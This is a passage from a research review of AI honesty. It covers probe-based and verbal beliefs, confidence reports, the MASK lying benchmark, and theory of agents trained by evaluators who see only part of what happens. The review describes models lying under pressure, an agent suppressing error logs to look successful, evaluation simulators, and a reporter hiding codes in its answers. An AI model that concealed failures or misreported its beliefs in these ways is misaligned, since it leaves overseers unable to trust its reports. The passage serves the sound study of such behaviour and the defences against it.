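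Lidayan and colleagues reduced such errors by rewarding accurate beliefs during training. In a code-breaking game where a program could calculate which digits were still possible, a small model trained this way made 9.0 wrong guesses per game on average, compared with 10.8 without the extra reward and 9.7 for a model that kept its full history. For a programming task with no such calculation, they rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the user's latest message. The share of tests that the finished code passed rose from 46% to 48%, compared with 52% with the full history. This reward encourages the model to keep information, but it doesn't measure whether the model draws the right conclusions or states the right degree of confidence.

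*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan et al., 2026) attaches one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "doubtful" and "unknown", to each written claim. Across three text games, a 4-billion-parameter model using these labels succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained to act directly from its history. With only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", success fell to 65%, so the intermediate labels evidently helped the model choose actions.

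It is much less clear whether the labels were accurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and found that the Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. They call this well calibrated, but an agent that said 50% to everything would do better, scoring 0.25. The conversion may be partly to blame, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of 0 and so scores an honest admission of ignorance as a confident denial. The training is also a poor fit for honest reporting, because one of its rewards is for using a wide range of labels, whether or not the model's evidence varies.

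The table shows what each of the main systems still depends on.

| System | What it can consider | What the update depends on | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief-State Engine* | States on a fixed list | Correct probabilities, and few enough states to calculate | Anything not on the list |
| Kumar and colleagues | Listed objects and places | Hand-written rules for the game | Objects that are somewhere unlisted |
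| Liao and colleagues | Conclusions a language model proposes | The model's estimates of how strong the evidence is | True probabilities, and conclusions nobody proposed |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Anything the model can write | The model's own reasoning | Omitted evidence, and often degrees of confidence |
| Singh and colleagues | Written claims, mostly of five chosen kinds | The model's reasoning, trained with another model as judge | Finer degrees of confidence, and often the links between claims |

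An external belief makes honesty easier to check if the agent has no other information. When the language model sees only the stored belief, as in *Belief-State Engine*, an evaluator can compare its report with the same probabilities it used to act. An agent that can choose whether to consult a tracker may instead rely on its own reading of the history. If the tracker assigns "left" a probability of 90% and the agent reports 60%, the agent may be misreporting its belief or honestly reporting a different one.

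## Whether a model's statements match its internal beliefs

A probe can estimate a hidden variable from a model's activations, and the model can give its own estimate when asked. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared these estimates in games with hidden information. In four of five tasks, the probe's estimate (the internal belief) was closer to the truth than the model's answer (the verbal belief). The models may have known more than they said, but there are other explanations, only some of which involve dishonesty.

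### Three games

Sobotka and colleagues tested three models with openly available weights on three games: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a payoff table sets their scores. The model sees the table and all past moves, but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of choosing A. The second is a version of poker in which three players each hold one card from a 20-card deck. In the third, The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the players then vote on who the chameleon is.

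The linear probes read the model's activations just before it chose its action. To get its verbal beliefs, the researchers gave it the same record of the game and asked about the hidden variable.

| Game | What the model had to infer | More accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated A-or-B game | Opponent's strategy | Internal |
| Repeated A-or-B game | Nash equilibrium (strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) | Internal |
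| Poker | An opponent's card | Internal |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Internal |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Verbal |

A probe might work out the answer itself from moves that the network has only stored. Sobotka and colleagues checked this with Llama on the A-or-B games by training an equally simple predictor on the raw game data. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or at telling which of two described types the opponent was. So the network had already done some of the computation needed to find the equilibrium and the opponent's type.

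The comparison still gives the probes an advantage. In the A-or-B games, each probe learned from about 2,600 games whose answers the researchers knew, while the model received no training to answer the questions. A trained probe can correct a consistent bias, just as a listener can learn to read a certain forecaster's 0.4 as 0.2. The internal belief did worse than the verbal answers on only one task, which was also the only one without a trained probe. In that task the possible secret words change from game to game, so the researchers instead measured how closely the activations matched the network's own representation of each word. Using the same A-or-B games to fit a correction to the verbal answers would show how much of the gap comes from the probes' training.

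Training the models to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap, since versions of Qwen3 without that training mostly showed the gap too.

### Updating over many rounds

Sobotka and colleagues also asked whether the models changed their beliefs by the right amount as evidence arrived. They used the Bayesian coherence coefficient, a measure that Imran and colleagues introduced for the probabilities a model gives to output tokens. Let z and z′ be two hypotheses, such as two types of opponent, and let b be the model's belief. After observation o in round t, the belief changes by

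Δ = ln [bₜ(z) ÷ bₜ(z′)] − ln [bₜ₋₁(z) ÷ bₜ₋₁(z′)],

and Bayes' rule says that it should change by

Λ = ln [Pr(o | z) ÷ Pr(o | z′)].

The coefficient for round t is the correlation between Δ and Λ across many games. In the tiger problem, Λ is ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15), or about 1.73, for every growl from the left. An agent that moves from 0.5 to 0.85 after one growl has changed its belief by exactly this amount. If a second growl moves it only to 0.90, the change is 0.46, about a quarter of what it should be.

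Internal beliefs began with much higher coefficients than verbal ones, but both declined. The coefficient for internal beliefs had fallen below half its initial value by round 10 in the A-or-B games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Poker and The Chameleon have no known formula for Pr(o | z), so the researchers used the model's own probabilities for what a player would do under each hypothesis. In those two games, the coefficient therefore measures whether the model is consistent with itself.

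A correlation ignores scale, so an agent that always updated its beliefs a quarter as much as it should would still score 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also fitted a line relating Δ to Λ. For Llama in the A-or-B games, the line's slope was about 1 in early rounds and fell below 1 later, which means the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Probe errors could explain part of the decline in slope for internal beliefs, since each update is the difference between two probe estimates, but they can't explain the decline for verbal beliefs.

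Even if an agent's final report on a long task matched its internal belief exactly, that belief might give too little weight to what the agent had recently learned.

### Beliefs that the models didn't act on

In the A-or-B games, the action with the highest expected payoff under the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure makes the models look worse than they were because the comparison uses the probability a model gives to each action, so even a model that gave the better action a probability of 0.99 would count as earning less. A better guide is that Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed almost all of the rest. Acting on the models' verbal beliefs would also have earned more than their own play.

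To test whether the internal beliefs influenced actions, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found. They then compared the model's choices with a target, the choices it made when the corresponding belief was true. In the A-or-B games, the shift brought the choices closer to the target in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, it did so in about 50%. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected the models' choices much more but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, partly because the choices depended on irrelevant features. Llama, for example, strongly favoured any action labelled "A".

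A model can also act well without the belief it seems to need. In one version of the game, the two types of opponent had different payoff tables, and the model had to infer the type from past moves. Both kinds of estimate were poor, in some cases little better than guessing, yet Llama chose the best response to the opponent's real type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have acted directly on the payoffs and past moves. An agent also doesn't need to know the type if the same action is best against both.

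### Dishonesty, lack of access and unused information

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard two growls from the left. A probe trained on many such games recovers a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, but the agent reports 0.6. The difference could have at least three explanations.

The agent may be dishonest. It believes 0.97, could say so, and says 0.6 because that serves some purpose.

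The model's estimate may guide its choice of door without reaching the part of the computation that produces its answer. Similarly, many people can type quickly without being able to say where each letter is on the keyboard, and they aren't lying if they get it wrong.

Alternatively, the agent may not use the information the probe detects. If it chooses between doors as an agent with 0.6 confidence would, its report matches the belief that guides its actions. The report is then honest, and the probe has measured something other than a belief.

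Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as an accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover when the model chooses its action, whether or not the model uses that estimate. That distinction matters for judging honesty, but not for their payoff result, because the available information would have supported better play either way. Their results fit the models failing to access or use the information better than they fit dishonesty, since the models had no obvious reason to mislead the researchers about an opponent's card. Models that could reason in writing before answering, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also stated more accurate beliefs in almost every task, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in working out an answer. But these are different models, whose activations are not public, so the researchers couldn't compare their answers with internal beliefs.

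### How models produce a stated confidence

Research on stated confidence shows more directly how a model's internal estimate can reach its report. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model evaluates its answer while writing it or only when asked for a confidence rating. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In their prompts, a line break came between the answer and the place where the model had to give its rating.

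Shifting the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the model's later rating. Replacing the line break's activations in a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one also lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. With a short prompt, about 21% of ratings changed when the researchers blocked the position that produces the rating from reading the line break. When they instead blocked it from reading the question and answer, only about 10% changed, no more than in a control condition. The model had therefore already formed and stored an evaluation, which it retrieved for the report.

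This evaluation reflects more than how probable the words of the answer were. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. In this case, the model has an internal state that its stated confidence can match, and changing that state changes the confidence it states.

The same experiments show that a probe alone isn't enough, because it can find information at a position where the model doesn't use it for its report. Probes also recovered the model's confidence from the position just after the line break, but shifting the activations there had no effect on the rating.

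Even a report that comes from a real self-evaluation may not convey the best estimate in the network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It cites Miao and Ungar, who found that one direction in a model's activations encodes how likely its answer is to be correct, and a perpendicular direction encodes how confident the model will say it is. Changing the activations along one direction would leave the other quantity unchanged, which could explain how a network can encode that an answer is doubtful and still report high confidence. But the two quantities can still be correlated, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes.

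### Whether decisions follow confidence

If a model's confidence is a belief, it should affect what the model does as well as what it says. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen answer, and separately asked it how confident it was. They then presented the same questions with an added option to abstain.

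The models tended to abstain when their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as alternatives such as the question's topic. Shifting Gemma's activations towards high confidence made it abstain less, and shifting them towards low confidence made it abstain more. The researchers found the direction for these shifts by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it did so only weakly, so the direction may partly represent the preference for answering itself. But in a follow-up analysis, they attributed most of the effect to a change in confidence rather than in the rule for abstaining.

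The models' stated confidence was worse than their answer probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, it helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for those probabilities. Stated confidence therefore carried information about what guided the models' decisions that the answer probabilities did not. Anyone who judged honesty by how close a report comes to the best available estimate would rate these statements as less honest, even though they partly reflect the beliefs on which the models acted.

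### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* tests for dishonesty using only a model's responses. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit. Other prompts ask about the same claim neutrally, usually three times. For yes-or-no claims, two related questions check that the answers are consistent. Another language model extracts the claim from each response. The benchmark counts the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts a neutral answer that the model gives consistently.

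This design addresses the problem of access, which is that a model may hold information that can't reach its output. A model that answers a neutral question correctly can evidently state the answer, so if it says the opposite under pressure, lack of access is unlikely to be the reason.

Of the ten models in the main results from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. The top scores have since improved a great deal.

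| Source | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | Best on its leaderboard | No lie in about 96% of examples |
| Scale Labs | GPT-4o (November 2024) | No lie in 60% |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Claude Mythos Preview | No lie in 95.4% |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Claude Opus 4.6 | No lie in 90.3% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | Dishonest in 0.67%, with altered grading |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | Dishonest in 1.90%, with altered grading |

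The leaderboard is Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples. The Claude figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, so its figures are not comparable with the others. But the change addresses a weakness in the original benchmark, which assumes an intention to mislead from the way its examples are written, without checking for one. A model that writes a speech for a fictional character could therefore count as lying.

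*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews one researcher's tests of seven newer models. It reports that most still fit the old pattern, in which models trained with more computing power lie more, but that two were far more honest than that pattern predicts.

A model can also score high because it lacks clear beliefs. The score is the share of examples without a lie, so it counts evasive responses and cases with inconsistent neutral answers. Scale Labs puts these at 25–35% of responses, depending on the model. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and answers "yes" 60% of the time. Its three neutral answers will all agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). In the other cases, the benchmark records no belief and therefore no lie. MASK scores therefore provide little evidence about honesty under uncertainty, which is when an agent with partial observations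 most needs to be honest.

MASK also compares one kind of report with another, so a model that gives the same false answer in both conditions will pass, whether it is mistaken, lacks access to a better estimate or lies consistently. Probes might detect such a case, but they can't show that the model was able to answer differently.

### Telling a lack of access from dishonesty

An experimenter could learn more by combining the two methods than by using either alone. They could start with the test for beliefs described earlier, which checks whether a model's choices follow a decoded estimate, and also ask the model for a report both with and without a reason to mislead. The pattern of results would be different under each explanation.

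| Explanation | Do the model's choices follow the decoded estimate? | Does its report match the estimate when it has no reason to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of access | Yes | No |
| Unused information | No | No |

In the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, the models' choices followed the decoded estimates only weakly, and their reports didn't match those estimates even when the models had no obvious reason to mislead. The models therefore fall somewhere between lacking access to the information and having it but not using it. The experiments didn't include a condition in which a model benefits from misreporting its estimate. If its reports became less accurate in that condition while its choices stayed the same, part of the remaining gap between its reports and its estimates would be dishonesty.

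A model can also have partial access to its internal beliefs. It may fail to state an estimate in a one-line answer but succeed after reasoning in writing. That success doesn't prove it had access all along, because it may have worked out the answer afresh from the evidence.

Tests of this kind need a separate probe for each variable, trained on known true values. Activation oracles might remove that requirement. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain their own activations in ordinary language. The oracles worked in settings unlike those they were trained on, and matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on benchmarks for auditing models. An investigator could train an oracle from the model behind an agent, ask it what probability the agent assigns to its tests passing, and compare the answer with the agent's report.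 But an oracle can do far more computation than a linear probe, so it might recover the evidence from the activations and draw a conclusion that the agent never drew. The investigator would still have to check that the agent's choices followed the oracle's answer.

### Access and the four views of honesty

An agent's lack of access to some of its own estimates is a problem for the view that honesty means reporting one's probabilities. If the belief state includes every estimate that guides the agent's choices, an agent that can't state one of them will violate the standard even when it tries to comply. Including only what the agent says when asked would avoid this, but then its reports could never be wrong about its beliefs. A more reasonable standard would cover the estimates that the agent can state in at least some circumstances, which MASK's neutral questions roughly identify. The findings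 on cached confidence suggest that some models could meet this standard for their own answers.

MASK fits the assertion view best because it compares outright claims without accounting for the model's confidence. The abstention experiments are also relevant to that view because they show that an internal estimate can control whether a model makes a claim at all, as a threshold for assertion requires.

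The distinction between lying and lacking access matters less if honesty depends on what the listener comes to believe, unless the definition also requires an intention to mislead. A user who hears "0.6" when the activations support 0.97 ends up with the same poor estimate in either case. A developer could help this user by displaying the probe's estimate next to the agent's answer, though this would not make the agent's own statements more honest.

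If a model chooses its reports for their value, as it does other actions, the gap between its internal and verbal beliefs may be one case of the gap between beliefs and actions. A network that fails to use an accurate estimate when it chooses between A and B may fail in the same way when it chooses what to say. Rewarding it for honest reports might then have little effect on its other decisions, or it might strengthen the use of the estimate in both reports and decisions. Training a model only on its reports and measuring whether its play improves could show which of these happens.

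## Training with an evaluator who sees less than the agent

Training a model on its reports requires an evaluator to judge them, and the evaluator often sees only part of what happened. A user who rates a software agent may read only a short log of a job that changed hundreds of files, even if the agent can see the full state. A proper scoring rule makes the honest probability the best report only if the evaluator finds out what happened. When much of it is hidden, training favours whatever makes the visible part look good, whether or not that is an honest report.

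### The return as it appears to the evaluator

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, were the first to treat this problem formally. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its simplest form, people choose the better of two attempts at a task, a learning system infers a reward function from their choices, and the AI trains to maximize that reward. Earlier theory assumed people could see everything that happened.

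In their model, the agent observes the full state. An attempt produces a sequence of states s, whose total reward, or return, is G(s). The evaluator sees only the matching sequence of observations, O(s), and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about which states produced it. These probabilities make up the belief matrix, which has a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each sequence of states. To the evaluator, the return appears to be

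G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′).

The evaluator usually prefers the attempt with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. If the learning system is designed as though the evaluator saw everything, it infers G_obs instead of G. The agent then learns to maximize its average apparent return, J_obs, instead of its average true return, J. This model uses an idealized evaluator, who knows what they want and calculates expected values correctly.

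Overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. Underestimation error, E⁻, is the same in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to the policy with the highest true return:

- deceptive inflation, in which the agent increases both the overestimation error and its apparent return;
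- overjustification, in which the agent reduces the underestimation error but earns a lower true return.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting going over last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem covers cases where each state always looks the same to the evaluator. Suppose training produces a policy that has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The learned policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

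E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower.

Neither definition refers to what the agent believes or intends. Deceptive inflation depends on what the evaluator comes to believe, as in the listener-based view of honesty, so an agent can commit it without asserting anything false.

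### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues work through an example in which an agent installs a graphics driver and then may try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, and trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because the evaluator would dislike it more than a visible one.

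If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped it, for a return of 1, or may have hidden a failure, for a return of −4 − r. Let p be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The apparent return is then 1 − p(5 + r), compared with −4 for a failure that the agent logs openly. Hiding the failure pays if

p < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

When r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83, so an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not may still reward the agent for hiding one. The table shows the returns when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

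| Policy after installing the driver | True return | Apparent return, p = 0.5 | Apparent return, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At p = 0.5 the agent learns to hide errors, and the evaluator overestimates its return by 1.5 on average. At p = 0.9 it learns to log them, which is the best policy.

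The evaluator's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should skip it, for a return of 1. But at p = 0.9, skipping it looks like hiding a failure and has an apparent return of −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging has a real and apparent return of −2.5, so the agent learns overjustification, attempting an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

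A second example is closer to the problem of unfinished work. An agent has installed Python, which is worth 1, and should now try to install the NumPy package, which is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. Suppose the chance of success is one half and the evaluator is 90% confident that a log without errors means success. Skipping NumPy then appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, although it is worth only 1, and the agent learns to skip it. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, the agent learns to install NumPy with a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. The true return is then 2.5, compared with 3 for installing it with the default log.

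Skipping NumPy formally counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though it gives the evaluator no information. The evaluator stops underestimating quiet successes only because there are none left. The theorem is correct, but its definition of "overjustification" is broader than the everyday idea of explaining too much.

These are tiny constructed problems. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one led by Carson Denison and the other by Jiaxin Wen, as evidence that the same thing happens in practice. In both, language models learned deceptive behaviour from the feedback of evaluators with limited information or time.

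### Correcting for the evaluator's limited view

The problem arises partly because the evaluator's belief doesn't depend on what the agent has learned to do. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. An evaluator who knew that this agent always attempts CUDA and hides failures would be certain that the attempt had failed if CUDA were missing from the log, though an evaluator who knew the policy that well would have little need for the log.

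Evaluators can't always solve the problem by giving different feedback. Suppose a good outcome and a bad one look identical to the evaluator, and a mediocre one looks different. The agent can reliably produce the bad or the mediocre outcome, but when it aims for the good one, it occasionally gets the mediocre one. If the feedback favours the appearance that the good and bad outcomes share, the agent does best to choose the bad outcome, which always has that appearance. Otherwise it chooses the mediocre one, so no feedback leads it to aim for the good outcome.

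A learning system could instead account for what the evaluator saw. If it knew the belief matrix, it could look for a reward function that explains the evaluator's choices given the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the two examples, with a simulated evaluator whose preferences they could calculate exactly. The true return of each policy is in brackets.

| Example | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the evaluator's view | Best policy |
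|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% suspicion of a hidden failure | Hide errors (3) | Hide errors (3) | Log errors (3.5) |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% suspicion of a hidden failure | Log errors (−2.5) | Skip (1) | Skip (1) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% confidence in a quiet success | Skip (1) | Default log (3) | Default log (3) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% confidence in a quiet success | Detailed log (2.5) | Default log (3) | Default log (3) |

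Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the corrected version found it in three. The fourth failed because the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of success with and without suppression, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is.

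Success is really worth 10, whether or not errors are suppressed. But if the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the same choices would also fit a value of 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without. With those values, hiding errors would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 = 8 and logging them would be worth −1.5. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which set of values is right, because they would all fit both.

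Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity exactly. Two return functions fit the same choices if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under every row of the belief matrix and some reward function could generate it. In the NumPy example, only the zero function meets both conditions, so the choices determine the returns. The second CUDA case leaves some ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck.

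If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But training a real system would require knowing how each evaluator interprets each log. People also don't have beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's beliefs about the features that matter to them. Each example in the experiment had only eight possible sequences of states, and the evaluator was perfectly known, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction is feasible for real people.

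Another option is to let the evaluator inspect the whole system after a randomly chosen share a of jobs. If the agent's reward is the average over inspected and uninspected jobs, the agent receives the same reward for a hidden failure as it would from an evaluator with suspicion p + a(1 − p). If r = 1 and the evaluator otherwise suspects nothing, inspections must cover 83% of jobs to remove the incentive to hide errors. If r = 45, 10% is enough. Spot checks are therefore most useful where the penalty for concealment is large, provided that an inspection reveals the full state.

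### Eliciting latent knowledge

Lang and colleagues leave out the possibility that the agent tells the evaluator what happened. They mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. If the evaluator believes such claims and can't check them, claiming success has a higher apparent return than saying nothing. But if the agent reported honestly, the evaluator could ask about the hidden part of the state and give better feedback.

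Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI to give honest reports. They imagine a vault that contains a diamond and several cameras. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The developers train the reporter on situations they understand, and it learns to answer correctly in those situations.

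Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents as happening in the vault. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the predicted video. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks a camera to show it still in place, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC asks only for honest answers to questions that have an unambiguous answer that the model knows. This excludes most of the difficulties of reporting uncertainty, but the problem is still unsolved.

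### When true answers are also honest

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem and count an answer as honest if it is the agent's best guess. Their main example is an AI agent that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured sunshine, but it affects the other measurements, so the agent can estimate whether the sun was shining. The developers see the same reports and also have to guess. The reward they give can therefore depend on whether they think an answer about sunshine is right, but not directly on whether it is right.

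Friedl and colleagues show that a capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Their standard for capability is demanding, because the agent must act almost optimally however the environment changes. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, while the agent's reward depends on the real wind speed, measured at another station. A capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

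The proof uses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent this adaptable must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. The errors in its probabilities shrink as the agent gets closer to optimal. If the agent's observations determine the answer, a perfect model would give the true answer a probability of 1, so an agent whose error is below one half gives it a probability above one half, and its best guess is correct.

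This helps with questions that the developers can check, because rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones. It doesn't help with questions about sunshine, where the developers can reward only the answers they believe.

### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Suppose the developers assume that every dry day is sunny. The agent has learned that dry, cold, windless days are usually foggy, and it gives sunshine a probability of 0.1 on such a day. If it answers "not sunny", the developers will mark it wrong. An agent that maximizes its reward will therefore say "sunny", even though it believes sunshine is unlikely.

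Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable when the agent can tell that the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal under the training reward is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, which answers as the evaluator would. The term is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator could be another AI or an automated test.

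Random mistakes are less harmful. Suppose the developers judge sunshine correctly but record the wrong verdict at random one time in ten. On the foggy day, "not sunny" has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of earning the reward, compared with 0.18 for "sunny", so the honest answer is still more likely to be rewarded.

Asking for probabilities wouldn't solve the problem. If the developers apply the Brier score but use their own verdict as the outcome, the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability that they will decide it was sunny. On the foggy day this is 1, although the agent believes the probability that it was sunny is 0.1. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards the agent for predicting the developers' verdict.

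The theorem applies to exactly optimal agents. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes on 1% of training questions, an agent that gives the true answer to every question still earns 99% of the possible reward. Training that stops short of the optimum could leave such an agent honest, but further training would push it to learn those mistakes.

### Why perfect feedback isn't enough

Developers could respond by training only on questions they can judge correctly. In the weather example, they could use reports from a region without fog, where every dry day is sunny. The table shows what would happen if they later used the agent somewhere else.

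| Report | Truth | Developers' verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training region, dry | Sunny | Sunny | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
| Training region, rain | Not sunny | Not sunny | "Not sunny" | "Not sunny" |
| Foggy region, dry, cold and windless | Not sunny | Sunny | "Not sunny" | "Sunny" |

Both agents earn the full reward on every training report. Friedl and colleagues formalize this by defining two goals, one satisfied by giving the true answer and the other by matching the evaluator's verdict. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals there. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore perfectly capable in training. If the training method might produce any agent that is this capable, it might produce that one. Outside training, that agent will give a false and dishonest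 answer whenever the evaluator is wrong.

If an engineer correctly labels ordinary code as working or faulty, an agent trained on those labels can learn either to detect faults or to predict the engineer's labels. These two policies give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the user most needs the agent's opinion.

The two theorems imply that developers who train an agent on questions they sometimes misjudge will directly reward dishonest answers, but if they leave those questions out, training does not determine how the agent will answer them.

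Scoring rules and auctions avoid this problem because they reward honesty each time someone reports. A well-designed auction gives bidders a reason to reveal what an object is worth to them, but only because the winner receives the object. Friedl and colleagues want an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody is scoring its answers.

### What the theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues make some assumptions that make the problem easier than it is. They rule out ontology mismatch and errors of observation, and they assume that every question refers clearly to one variable. They also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. Without these assumptions, there would be more ways to fail.

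The theorems on truthful answers and learnable mistakes also assume a single decision that affects nothing in the environment except the agent's reward. They do not cover, for example, an answer that leads a user to install a program that then affects the reward.

The theorem about perfect feedback depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. It follows quickly that the developers can't be certain of avoiding a dishonest result, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely one is. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that a solution must give developers some reason to expect the honest agent instead of the evaluation simulator. More correct answers from the same kinds of situation won't be enough, because that reason has to come from something other than how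 the agent behaves in training.

### Favouring honest solutions

Real training methods are unlikely to be strictly indifferent, since they find some solutions more easily than others. The Alignment Research Center worries that this could favour the wrong reporter. The direct translator has to convert the predictor's representation of the world into human terms, which may be complicated. If simulating a person is simpler and faster, a general preference for simple solutions will make the problem worse.

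In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to favour the direct translator and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups them into families and gives a counterexample to each. The table shows five of the ideas.

| What training would favour | Why this might select honest answers | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the predictor's state | The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | The reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describes any world that fits the video |
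| Answers that change little when the predictor's state changes little | The human simulator changes its answer abruptly when tampering becomes too quick to see | The predictor may store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Answers that depend on few of the predictor's activations | The direct translator doesn't need to know what the video will show | Sometimes it takes fewer activations to work out what a person will believe |
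| Answers that help another AI with some task | Honest answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Small changes to a reporter that was honest with a simpler predictor | Staying honest may take a smaller change than switching to simulation | The improved predictor may represent the world in a new way that needs a whole new translator |

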